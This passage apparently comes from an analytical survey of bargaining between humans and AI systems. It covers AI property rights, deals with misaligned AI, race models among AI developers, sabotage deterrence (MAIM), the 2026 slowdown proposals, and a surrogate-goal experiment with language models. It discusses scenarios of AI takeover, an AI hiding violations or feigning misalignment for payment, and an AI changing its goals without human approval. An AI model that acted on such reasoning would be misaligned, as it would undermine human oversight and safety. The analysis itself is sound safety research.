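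Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Courts can enforce ordinary exchanges, such as trading a vaccine for computing time. In their model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by attacking. They cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. For example, Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today.

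The model ignores discounting, and Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more exchanges were needed. But if each exchange is worth only 99.9 percent as much as the one before, even an endless series is worth just 3,000, less than the 5,000 from attacking. Trade is worth more than that only if each side values the next exchange at more than 99.94 percent of the current one. Larger gains lower this threshold, to 99.4 percent if each exchange were worth 30.

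Mutual attack also remains an equilibrium. If peaceful trade is worth 10,000 to each side, a side should trade if it thinks the other is more than 17 percent likely to do the same. If trade is worth 6,000, that threshold rises to 50 percent.

Trade can shift power too, since an AI system could use the computing time it earns to become more capable. To limit this, Salib and Goldstein would give AI systems no right to improve themselves, copy themselves freely or keep their activities private. They would make the other rights conditional on not using wealth to become more dangerous. Fines could deter an AI system that owned property, because it would have something to lose. Humans would still have to detect violations to enforce these limits, and an AI system might be able to hide them.

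### Trust and the price of a deal

An AI system has good reasons to doubt human promises. A developer can't bind future governments, and its own policies may change. The system may be unable to tell a genuine offer from a test designed to expose it. Once it admits that its goals differ from its developer's, it loses the advantage of secrecy, and the developer may retrain it instead of keeping its promise.

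A developer could build trust by keeping small promises and never using fake offers as traps, though giving up fake offers would rule out some useful safety tests. It could also place the payment with an independent trustee before the AI system revealed anything.

Stronger safeguards reduce the share of resources that humans give up in a deal with an AI system. Suppose an AI system has a 20 percent chance of winning a conflict that would destroy a fifth of all resources. Conflict is then worth 16 percent of the original resources to it, and the Nash bargaining solution gives it 26 percent. If better security reduced its chance of winning to 5 percent, conflict would be worth 4 percent to it and its share under the deal would fall to 14 percent.

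Better safeguards also reduce the trust a deal requires. If the system would get nothing when humans broke their promise, it should accept a promised share of 0.26 only if it thinks they are at least 62 percent likely to keep their word. With better safeguards and a promised share of 0.14, 29 percent is enough. But if humans announced the safeguards long before they worked, the system would have a reason to act before then.

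### Whether payment rewards misalignment

In this example, an AI system that secretly raised its chance of winning from 5 to 20 percent would get a share of 0.26 instead of 0.14. Giving misaligned systems a share could therefore encourage them to become more dangerous or to make threats. It could also lead well-behaved systems to pretend to be misaligned.

One reply is to pay AI systems for work and information rather than for restraint. Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, an AI system earns money by supplying something a buyer wants, and an aligned system could earn as much for the same work.

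Humans could also offer every system the same terms, however dangerous it is. A fixed share slightly above 0.16 would satisfy both a system with a 5 percent chance of winning and one with a 20 percent chance, and neither would gain by exaggerating its strength. But humans would give the weaker system more than necessary, and a system with a 40 percent chance would still refuse. Fey and Ramsay's result about private information implies the same trade-off, since guaranteeing peace can require giving a weak party as much as a strong one.

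Neither reply addresses an AI system that can offer only to refrain from harm. Humans could refuse any demand that would leave them worse off than if the system didn't exist. Like other policies of refusal, this deters threats only if the system believes it and learns of it before committing itself. Refusing all deals would avoid rewarding threats, but it would leave a misaligned system few options besides hiding, submitting or fighting.

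### AI systems far stronger than humans

A far stronger AI system might lose almost nothing by fighting, so the bargaining model would no longer give reason to expect peace. Goldstein therefore limits his argument to systems of roughly human-level power. Salib and Goldstein accept the objection for an AI system of unlimited power but think that cooperation could continue with systems well above human level. To disregard the losses from war, a system would need to be almost certain that it could win quickly and with little loss, before humans could destroy the resources it wanted.

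They also argue that an AI system could gain from hiring people even if it were better than them at everything. A lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her tax return in half an hour is better off paying an accountant $300, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in lost work. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers so that it could use its chips for something more valuable.

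This argument shows that trading with people can be better for an AI system than leaving them alone, but not that it is better than taking what they own. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that if an AI system were short of energy that people also need, it would do better to seize the power supply and let people starve.

Peace can be fragile even when one side's advantage in power is limited. If an AI system had a 99 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 1 percent of all resources, both sides would prefer a deal that gave humans between about 1 and 2 percent. But if the AI system had to use more than 1 percent of all resources to keep such a deal, for example by monitoring humans, no deal would leave both sides better off than war. A better deal made while humans were stronger would help only if something still bound the AI system to it after humans became weaker.

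Salib and Goldstein mention that humans might keep some bargaining power by building an automatic system that would destroy resources the AI system valued if the AI system took over. If war would destroy half of all resources instead of 1 percent, the Nash solution would give humans about 25 percent instead of 1.5 percent. However, the automatic system would also make any war far worse, and it might go off by accident. A sufficiently capable AI system might also disable it before attacking.

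## Races, preventive attack and slowdown agreements among states and AI developers

Humans may never act as a single party when bargaining with AI systems, because the companies and states that build those systems compete with one another. Each may take risks it would rather avoid if it fears that a less careful rival will finish first. They could agree to slow down, or one could try to stop another by force.

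### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *µ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first, and that AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

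A team gets 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, but a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose there are *n* teams, none knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all choose the same *s*. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the cut gains it *εse*/*µ*. But it would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, which costs it *ε*/*n* on average. The gain equals the cost when

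*s* = *µ*/(*en*).

If this exceeds 1, every team chooses complete safety. The table shows the chance of a disaster with two teams and *µ* equal to 1, both in this case and when the teams know more.

| Value of a rival's success (1 − *e*) | Teams know nobody's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.25 | 33% | 62% | 56% |
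| 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The less a team gets from a rival's success, the more safety it gives up to win. In the top left case, each team wins half the time and its AI works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both teams chose complete safety, each would expect 0.5. Both would therefore gain from an agreement to be safe, but each would also gain by secretly breaking it.

More competitors increase the chance of disaster, from 50 percent with two teams to 80 percent with five. The chance falls to zero if *µ* is 2, because winning then depends more on skill and less on cutting corners.

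Knowledge of capabilities also raises the risk, because a team that knows it is weak can win only by taking chances. When everyone's capabilities are public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*, the level of enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster. Inspection can prevent fights that arise from private information, but in a race the leader may learn from it how little time it has for precautions. Combining inspection with limits on what the teams may do would be safer.

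### Disaster for everyone and defeat for one side

Armstrong and colleagues set the value of a disaster at 0 and the value of a team's own success at 1. On any scale, enmity is (*W* − *L*)/(*W* − *D*), where *W* is the value to a team of its own success, *L* is the value to it of a rival's success, and *D* is the value to it of a disaster.

Suppose success is worth 100 and both defeat and disaster are worth nothing. Enmity is then 1, and two teams that know neither their own capability nor each other's run a 50 percent risk of disaster. If disaster is instead worth −100 to every team, enmity falls to 0.5 and neither team takes any risk. But if defeat is also worth −100, because the winner would dominate the loser, enmity returns to 1 and the risk to 50 percent.

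Teams racing to develop AI are more careful when a shared disaster would be worse, and more reckless when losing the race would be worse. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the United States and China are already in a "suicide region", where both know the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

The same contrast determines whether a race resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, models two countries that each choose once between a careful strategy and a faster one that neglects risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI. Both know the same facts and agree about the benefits of being first and the risks of haste.

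Suppose that being first is worth 12 and being second is worth 2. The countries have equal chances of being first if they choose the same strategy, but one that rushes alone has an 80 percent chance. AGI built in a rush lowers both countries' payoffs by the same amount on average, whoever builds it. The table shows one country's expected payoffs.

| Cost to each country of rushed AGI | Both are careful | It rushes alone | Only its rival rushes | Both rush |
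|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 9.2 | 3.2 | 6 |
| 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 20 | 7 | −6 | −12 | −13 |

When the shared cost is 1, each country does better by rushing whatever its rival does, so both rush and get 6 instead of 7. When the shared cost is 20, being careful is always better. When it is 5, each country does best by matching the other, as in the stag hunt between humans and AI systems, and should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than two thirds likely to be careful too. If the shared cost were 10, a likelihood of one in six would be enough.

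Katzke and Futerman (2024) describe the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, as a trust dilemma of this kind. They argue that the assumptions that make a state want to race also imply that racing could lead to a great-power war or loss of control of the AI. But if defeat were worth −18 instead of 2, rushing would again be better whatever the rival did, even with a shared cost of 5.

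Rivals also have little reason to agree to a slowdown when the risk of disaster is very low. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that both sides prefer racing to pausing if a disaster is unlikely enough and the winner would gain more than the loser would lose.

### What the RAND result depends on

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models competition between the United States and China, starting with a Prisoner's Dilemma and adding complications one at a time. In the starting game, cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the two states sabotage each other. New "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of a preemptive strike each make the competition worse. Adding risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misalignment and proliferation, can create conditions for the two states to cooperate on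 limiting the technology's spread.

Shared risk has this effect only if it harms both states, both take it seriously, and restraint reduces it. In the numerical example, a state that is careful while its rival rushes still faces four fifths of the cost, because the rival will probably build AGI first. A state that is sure its rival will rush therefore does better to rush too, unless the shared cost is above 15.

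Disagreement about the risk can be worse for the country that takes it more seriously. If one country rates the shared harm at 20 and the other rates it at 1, the first is careful and the second rushes. The worried country then bears most of the risk and usually loses the race. Each country therefore has a reason to hide its worry, which makes an agreement harder to reach.

Treating each state as a single player also leaves out the companies that do most AI development. These companies might race each other even though their government wants to slow down, or they might want a slowdown that the government refuses to require.

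### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

Shifts in power could also break an agreement to slow down. In *Paradigm Shift*, Lake and Wan (2025) count them among the main obstacles to lasting deals between states. Advanced AI could make a state much stronger very quickly, giving its rivals the usual motive for preventive war.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed turning this danger into a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would threaten to sabotage any rival project that seemed likely to give one country dominance or to escape human control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the proposal in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They point out that the data centres used to train advanced AI are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, that most developers have weak security, and that a powerful state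 could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

Sabotage could begin with cyberattacks and end with the destruction of data centres. To keep the threat of sabotage stable, states would discuss which activities they would not tolerate, escalate in steps, and allow some inspection. They would also avoid protecting their own projects so heavily that rivals could no longer sabotage them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares such arrangements to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences that might have undermined nuclear deterrence.

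### Whether rivals could see the danger in time

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully autonomous AI research, in which AI systems develop their successors without people, as a reason for sabotage. But such research may have no clear starting date. Wildeford and Delaney contrast this with nuclear deterrence, where an attack is unmistakable, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. Delaney adds in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that a state could expand its computing capacity and training runs so gradually that no single step would seem to justify an attack.

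Another critic, David Abecassis, argued that autonomous research might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that inspections could support earlier limits. They also argue that a vague limit can deter. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test that threshold.

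This reply is only partly convincing. A state can avoid crossing a vague limit on cyberattacks by not attacking at all, but a vague limit on AI research is harder to avoid because companies already have strong commercial reasons to pursue the research that would eventually cross it. A state might cross the limit by mistake, or might attack a rival that hasn't crossed it.

### Whether the threat would deter

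Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND objected that giving in to the threat leaves a state about as badly off as being sabotaged, since it loses its project either way. By the earlier calculation about threats, such a state should continue unless sabotage is certain to succeed. For example, if its project is worth 100 and sabotage has an 80 percent chance of destroying it, the state loses 100 by stopping and an average of 80 by continuing.

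The threat works better if it demands less. If the state could satisfy its rival by giving up only the riskiest methods, at a loss of 30, it would do better to comply. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly recommend aiming threats at especially dangerous paths, so that states choose safer ones. They add that even a state that kept racing would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down.

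Whether a state would carry out a threat of sabotage is also uncertain. The threat is in one respect more credible than most, because sabotage directly benefits the attacker by delaying a project it fears. But the target might retaliate, and both states might have nuclear weapons. Delaney observes that AI infrastructure is closely tied to economic and military power, so the target might see an attack as more hostile than the attacker intended. The target might also assume that its rival was bluffing. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

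Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the race itself creates the danger of escalation, with or without their proposal. States would indeed have reasons to attack each other's projects even if nobody had proposed deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja add that early, limited attacks could show a rival that it had crossed a line, and Delaney notes that starting small would also leave time to negotiate before an all-out war. But some measures that make sabotage less likely to escalate also make it easier. Delaney suggests that supporters of deterrence should put data centres in remote places, to spare lives, and should not give them the strongest cybersecurity, so that a rival could use a cyberattack instead of a missile. Weaker security could also help a rival or a criminal group steal a dangerous model.

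Delaney considers a case where the United States leads and China threatens sabotage. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down. The chance of all three is about 25 percent. These estimates are one analyst's judgements, but they show how a plan can be unlikely to work even when each of its three steps is plausible. Delaney adds that even a successful standoff would last only if each side could verify that the other was not secretly building superintelligence.

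### The 2026 proposals to slow development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI developers to slow down. As he recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that democratic governments and industry jointly govern the pace of AI, and that the United States coordinate with China on safety while keeping its export controls. His November essay proposed legislation requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems improve their successors, and measures to pace frontier development.

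These proposals and the sabotage plan both address the danger of AI systems that build better AI systems. Amodei would rely on law within the United States and on international agreement. He opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely.

Anthropic has adopted some restraints on its own. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one, and it has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The race models would predict this difference, because a company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, while a legal requirement would make them wait too.

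Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably in September to Anthropic's proposal to slow the AI race. He also points out that Anthropic was winning that race, and he questions whether the industry should police itself. A slowdown that preserves the current order suits the leader best, so rivals may want something in return for agreeing to one. A company gives up little by publicly supporting a slowdown until it has to delay a product.

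Only an act of Congress would bind every American developer. *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* (White) described policymakers as struggling to find consensus in September, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reported that the November proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, but Parekh describes a continuing dispute between Amodei and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, over China and openly released AI models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) calls for steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators, but its commitments are voluntary.

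Embedded evaluators could check some of these promises. To confirm that a company had waited before using a model for research, they would need to see its internal records. The public and foreign governments cannot see these records, so a rival state would need other evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja mention AI-assisted inspections of data centres and methods for verifying where chips are. Such checks might reveal a large training run, but would be less useful for showing whether a company was using an existing model to design a new one.

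China would also have to agree to any worldwide slowdown. Amodei's combination of cooperation and export controls fits the model by Armstrong and colleagues in one respect: a bigger lead lets the leader be safer. But a country that expects to stay behind has less to gain from an agreement that preserves the gap, unless it fears a shared disaster more than defeat or gets something in return.

Shared concern about AI has at least led the US and Chinese governments to hold talks. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) reported that fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda for their September summit in Washington. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two sides agreed to create a channel for handling AI incidents and scheduled a dialogue on AI for November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*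 (Wu, 2026). The White House said the dialogue was meant "to exchange views on risks and benefits", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). These terms do not limit how fast either government can develop AI.

In November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen and agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions made with AI. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. Each would have difficulty checking the other's compliance, because the evidence is inside the other's military command systems, which states are especially reluctant to open to rivals.

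## Surrogate goals that redirect threats to something harmless

Limits on military AI or on the pace of research are effective only if rivals accept them and can check each other's compliance. A principal that expects threats can also act alone by giving its agent a surrogate goal, an added goal that draws threats away from what the principal cares about, so that even a threat that is carried out does the principal no harm.

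According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post in 2017. Eliezer Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, who might face death threats from someone who wants her money. She changes her preferences so that she also strongly wants no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimetres across to exist. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere instead of killing her. If she refuses and he carries out the threat, she is still alive. Baumann doubts that people could change their preferences this way, but thinks it more realistic for advanced AI systems.

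### How the redirection works

Later work mostly uses a simpler surrogate goal, preventing the threatener from burning its own money. The earlier threat had a demand of 60, a harm of 100 and an execution cost of 20. Suppose the threatener would spend the 20 on advertisements attacking a company, and the company's agent concedes 40 percent of the time.

The company now makes its agent care as much about the threatener burning 20 as about the threatener spending 20 on the advertisements. The agent therefore also concedes to 40 percent of threats to burn money. Either threat brings the threatener 60 if it works and costs 20 if it fails, so the threatener can switch to burning money at no loss.

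| Average per threat | Threat to run advertisements | Threat to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener's gain | 12 | 12 |
| Company's loss | 84 | 24 |
| Total destruction | 72 | 12 |

The company still loses an average of 24 by conceding, so surrogate goals do not solve extortion. They only ensure that an executed threat destroys nothing but the threatener's own money.

Surrogate goals work only when the threatener wants to do harm solely as leverage. A state that sabotages a rival's AI project gains from the delay itself, so it would not accept burning money as a substitute.

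Unlike a policy of never conceding, a surrogate goal leaves the threatener no worse off. Baumann worries that threateners might punish a target for adopting a policy that hurts them, and would aim the punishment at what the target really cares about. He suggests adopting a surrogate goal before any tougher policy, so that the surrogate goal deflects this punishment too. With a surrogate goal, the principal also doesn't have to judge how strong its bargaining position is, as it would if it offered the threatener a fixed payment to go away.

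### Conceding equally often

The agent has to take the new threat as seriously as the old one. If it conceded to only 30 percent of threats to burn money, those threats would bring the threatener an average of 4, and the threatener would go back to threatening advertisements. If the agent conceded to 50 percent, the threatener would switch to threatening to burn money, but the company would lose 30 on average instead of 24, and more people would find the company worth threatening.

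In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni calls the required property "concession equivalence". For any demand, the agent must be as likely to concede to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against its original goal. An agent can have this property without changing its preferences, as long as it responds to threats as though it had the surrogate goal.

If the agent treats the two threats as exactly equivalent, the threatener is indifferent between them and might still choose the harmful one. DiGiovanni solves this by making the surrogate threat slightly cheaper for the same chance of success. If the agent reacts to a threat to burn 19 as it would to a threat to spend 20 on advertisements, the threatener gains 12.6 by threatening to burn money and 12 by threatening advertisements. The drawback is that slightly more threats are profitable, because the threatener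 now breaks even when 24 percent of targets concede instead of 25 percent.

The agent could instead concede slightly less often to threats against the original goal. But a threatener that didn't know about surrogate goals would still make the original threat, and the agent would then refuse more often than its principal wanted.

### An experiment with language models

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tested whether language models could respond to ordinary and surrogate threats in the same way. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, then checked and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. In the ordinary version, it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version, it threatens to burn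 the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless version, in which the threatener threatens to waste money on something like baking pineapple pizzas.

The models needed detailed instructions for the test to work. Some tended never to give in, which would have made equal treatment trivial. Others gave in to pointless threats about as often as to real ones. The researchers therefore told the models that conceding is sometimes rational and that they should ignore threats that do the user no harm.

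They then compared four ways of adding the surrogate goal:

- **Prompting.** A single prompt explained surrogate goals and told the model to treat $1,000 burned by a threatener exactly like $1,000 spent on harming the user.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained the model further on surrogate threats paired with responses, in proportions that matched how often it conceded to the ordinary versions.
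- **Three steps.** The model first decided whether a text contained a surrogate threat. If so, it rewrote the text with an ordinary threat of equal cost, and then responded to the rewritten version.
- **Three steps with a trained translator.** This worked in the same way, but a model fine-tuned for the task did the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each step ran in a separate context, so the model making the decision never saw the surrogate threat. If it had, it might have reasoned that burning money would not hurt the user and refused the demand. When detection and translation work perfectly, the model must respond to the surrogate threat as it would to the ordinary one, because it sees the same text in both cases.

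To measure similarity, Oesterheld and colleagues sampled 20 responses per scenario. They compared how often the unmodified model conceded to the ordinary threat with how often the modified model conceded to the surrogate threat. They squared the difference, corrected it for chance, and averaged it over the scenarios. Without the correction, a model with a 50% chance of conceding to either threat would show an average squared difference of 0.025 in samples this small, equivalent to a gap of 16 percentage points. After correction, an error of 0.001 corresponds to a gap of about 3 points.

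Fine-tuning had the smallest error, the three-step method was close behind, and the simple prompt did much worse. Fine-tuning a model on its own responses worked better than fine-tuning it on responses from the stronger GPT-4. The gap between the simple prompt and the other methods is more informative than the order of the top two, because those two lack a good comparison on the same model. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, which refused so many translations in the three-step method that it gave valid results for just 55 of the 101 scenarios.

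### Side effects and limits of the experiment

An agent with a surrogate goal of preventing money from being burned might also act on that goal when nobody is making a threat, for example by campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. To check for this, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn, by accident or on purpose, but not as part of a threat. The table shows roughly how much each method changed the model's chance of acting to save the money.

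| Method | Change in behaviour when there is no threat |
|---|---|
| Three steps | 1–5 percentage points, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | About 9 points |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | Over 10 points |

Fine-tuning and the three-step method had no detectable effect on responses to ordinary threats, and little or no effect on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt changed responses to ordinary threats. It also made Claude 3 Opus much worse on the ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions, but did not lower GPT-4's scores. It lowered a few models' scores on a test of truthfulness. Oesterheld and colleagues favour the three-step method overall because it barely changes the model's behaviour when the model detects no surrogate threat.

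The experiment tested only the target's side of the proposal. No threatener chose between a harmful threat and a surrogate one, so the results do not show that threateners would switch to surrogate threats. The target could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. A real company faced with negative advertisements might respond with positive ones, but it is unclear what the matching response would be if the surrogate were burning money. An ordinary threat might also involve a third party that a surrogate threat would not. For such cases, Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

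The models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are also several generations behind current ones, and the fine-tuning took place in April 2024, two years before the paper appeared. Current models might follow the simple prompt well enough to make the three steps unnecessary. They might also be better at detecting that a surrogate threat is harmless, and so more likely to refuse it. A new test could separate these possibilities by running the same model with and without the surrogate threat visible when it decides.

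Such a test should also use current models as threateners, let them choose which threat to make, and record whether they understand the offer. A threatener that doesn't understand why burning money should work has little reason to try it. DiGiovanni reports that current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, the wider class of proposals that includes surrogate goals, even when researchers give them substantial background.

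### Whether the threatener would believe it

A threatener has good reason to be suspicious, because the company would like to announce a surrogate goal and then have its agent refuse every threat to burn money. Once threats have moved to the surrogate goal, each concession costs the company 60, while refusing costs it nothing.

Suppose the threatener thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the company is doing this. It then expects 36 percent of its threats to burn money to succeed, instead of 40 percent. If burning costs it 20, it expects to gain only 8.8, so it prefers to threaten to pay for advertisements. The company can make burning the better option again by having the agent react to slightly less than 15 burned as it would to 20 spent on advertisements. DiGiovanni's definition allows such a discount to compensate threateners for the risk that the surrogate threat won't work. But if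 the threatener thought there was a 50 percent chance of a bluff, no discount would be enough, even if burning cost it nothing.

An agent's ordinary behaviour provides little evidence that it really cares about a surrogate goal. People infer what others value largely from what they do, and an agent that often acts to protect its principal's business plainly cares about that business. But Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that a well-designed surrogate goal should have no effect on behaviour outside threats. The agent could spend some resources on the surrogate goal to prove its sincerity, but this would waste what the principal wanted to protect.

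Developers might avoid this trade-off by making an AI system's goals directly visible to others, giving the system its surrogate goal from the start, or letting a threatener run an accurate simulation of it. All three require more reliable inspection than today's neural networks allow. With the three-step method, a threatener could at least inspect the instructions and the code that connects the steps, but would still need proof that the agent was running them.

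A threatener that doesn't notice the surrogate goal, or doesn't believe the agent has it, will make the original threat. The company is then no worse off than before, as long as the agent still responds to original threats as it would have without the surrogate goal.

A threatener that does believe in the surrogate goal might threaten both goals at once to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann therefore recommends a surrogate goal that a threatener can violate to any degree. For example, if the agent cares more when more money is burned, a threatener can increase the pressure by threatening to burn more, instead of adding the advertisements to the threat.

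### Keeping the goal out of ordinary decisions

Baumann chose the platinum sphere because nothing like it occurs naturally, so Alice would almost never have to think about it. His more elegant option is a dormant goal that becomes active only when someone makes a threat. The detection step in the three-step method works much like this.

A dormant goal works only if the agent can tell threats from other offers. This is difficult because extortion and trade can have the same payoffs. A threat to burn banknotes is easier to detect than threats in general, but the agent still has to recognise one in vague or indirect language. The scenario set included options to make threats subtle or aggressive and to have the threatener argue that burning money matters, but the reported results did not use them.

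Baumann also considers a surrogate goal of preventing something the principal would like. For example, an agent might concede to stop the threatener from donating to the principal's favourite charity. Carrying out the threat would then do good. But the agent would do harm if it opposed such donations when nobody was making a threat, and the principal would have even more reason to want it to refuse to concede. Baumann considers this version particularly brittle.

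### Whether it would invite more threats

Ideally, a surrogate goal leaves threats exactly as attractive as before. If it is too easy to threaten, it attracts extortion, and if it is too hard to threaten, it fails to deflect it. Changing circumstances can upset this balance, as when better mining technology might make platinum spheres cheap. Burning money is less exposed to this problem because the agent can match the amount burned to what the original threat would have cost.

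The balance is harder to strike when only the threatener knows its costs. Some threateners might fear prosecution for defamation, while others can publish more easily because they already own a newspaper. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a threatener that knows what each threat would cost to carry out and chooses the less costly one. Making the surrogate threat less costly deflects more threats but also strengthens the threatener's bargaining position. Under the Nash bargaining solution, if the threat is fully credible, the target gives up half of whatever the threatener saves.

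Suppose the original threat costs 20 on average, and the cost of each threat varies independently between threateners with a standard deviation of 5. An executed threat against the original goal does 100 of harm, and threateners carry out 60 percent of threats. The model then gives these results:

| Average cost of the surrogate threat | Chance that the threatener chooses it | Average harm avoided | Average extra concession |
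|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 30 | 1.4 |
| 15 | 76% | 46 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 92% | 55 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 98% | 59 | 7.5 |

The lowest-cost surrogate threat is the best of these four for the target because it avoids so much harm. If an executed threat did only 25 of harm, an average cost of 10 would be better, since reducing it to 5 would avoid about 0.9 more harm but increase concessions by 2.4. Surrogate goals are therefore most useful against threats of catastrophic harm. The model leaves out the extra threats that a lower cost would attract, so it understates the downside of lowering the cost.

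A cautious threatener may need a much larger inducement to target the surrogate goal. *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener that cares about each goal's vulnerability to threats but is less sure about the surrogate goal's. Suppose it knows the original goal's vulnerability exactly but could easily misjudge the surrogate goal's by a factor of 2.7. A threatener that cares only about average vulnerability would switch if the surrogate goal seemed slightly more vulnerable. In one of Baumann's examples, a threatener that mainly fears picking an invulnerable target would switch only if the surrogate goal seemed more than 2.7 times as vulnerable on average. Baumann notes that real threateners may not have preferences that create such a severe trade-off.

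A principal may also bargain harder once it knows that executed threats will be harmless. DiGiovanni argues that the order of decisions may therefore matter. An agent that adopts the surrogate goal before deciding which threats to resist still has something to lose by its own standards. But if the principal sets the bargaining policy first, knowing that a surrogate goal will follow, it can tell the agent to refuse almost everything. Threateners that foresee this have no reason to switch to threatening the surrogate goal.

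Surrogate goals are also harder to use when several people share a concern. Alice's relatives want her to live too, so a death threat puts pressure on the whole family. If each relative adopts a different surrogate goal, an extortionist might still prefer the death threat because it affects them all at once. Baumann suggests that people with similar original goals should adopt similarly related surrogate goals, but he has no method for coordinating this. Some people might also do better by choosing an unusual surrogate goal that few others would bother to threaten.

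### Rules against changing goals

AI developers have good reasons to stop a system from changing its own goals. DiGiovanni considers a rule that forbids a system from changing its values without human approval. Under that rule, if a war between AI systems killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. He suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot consult humans, which he thinks would add very little risk of misalignment.

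The exception might be riskier than he suggests, because the system itself would have to judge whether a change qualified and whether humans were out of reach. A system with bad goals could misuse either judgement. Developers could avoid much of this risk by approving a particular surrogate goal in advance. They could also use something like the three-step method, which makes a model respond as though it had a surrogate goal without retraining it.

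Another problem, raised by Yudkowsky, is that the change might not last. After Alice comes to care about platinum spheres, she has the same reason to protect them that she once had to protect her life. She might adopt another surrogate goal to draw threats away from the spheres, or make herself stop caring about them. If each new surrogate threat had to cost the threatener 5 percent less than the one before, ten rounds would reduce that cost from 20 to about 12. Threats against her would then break even when only 17 percent of targets conceded.

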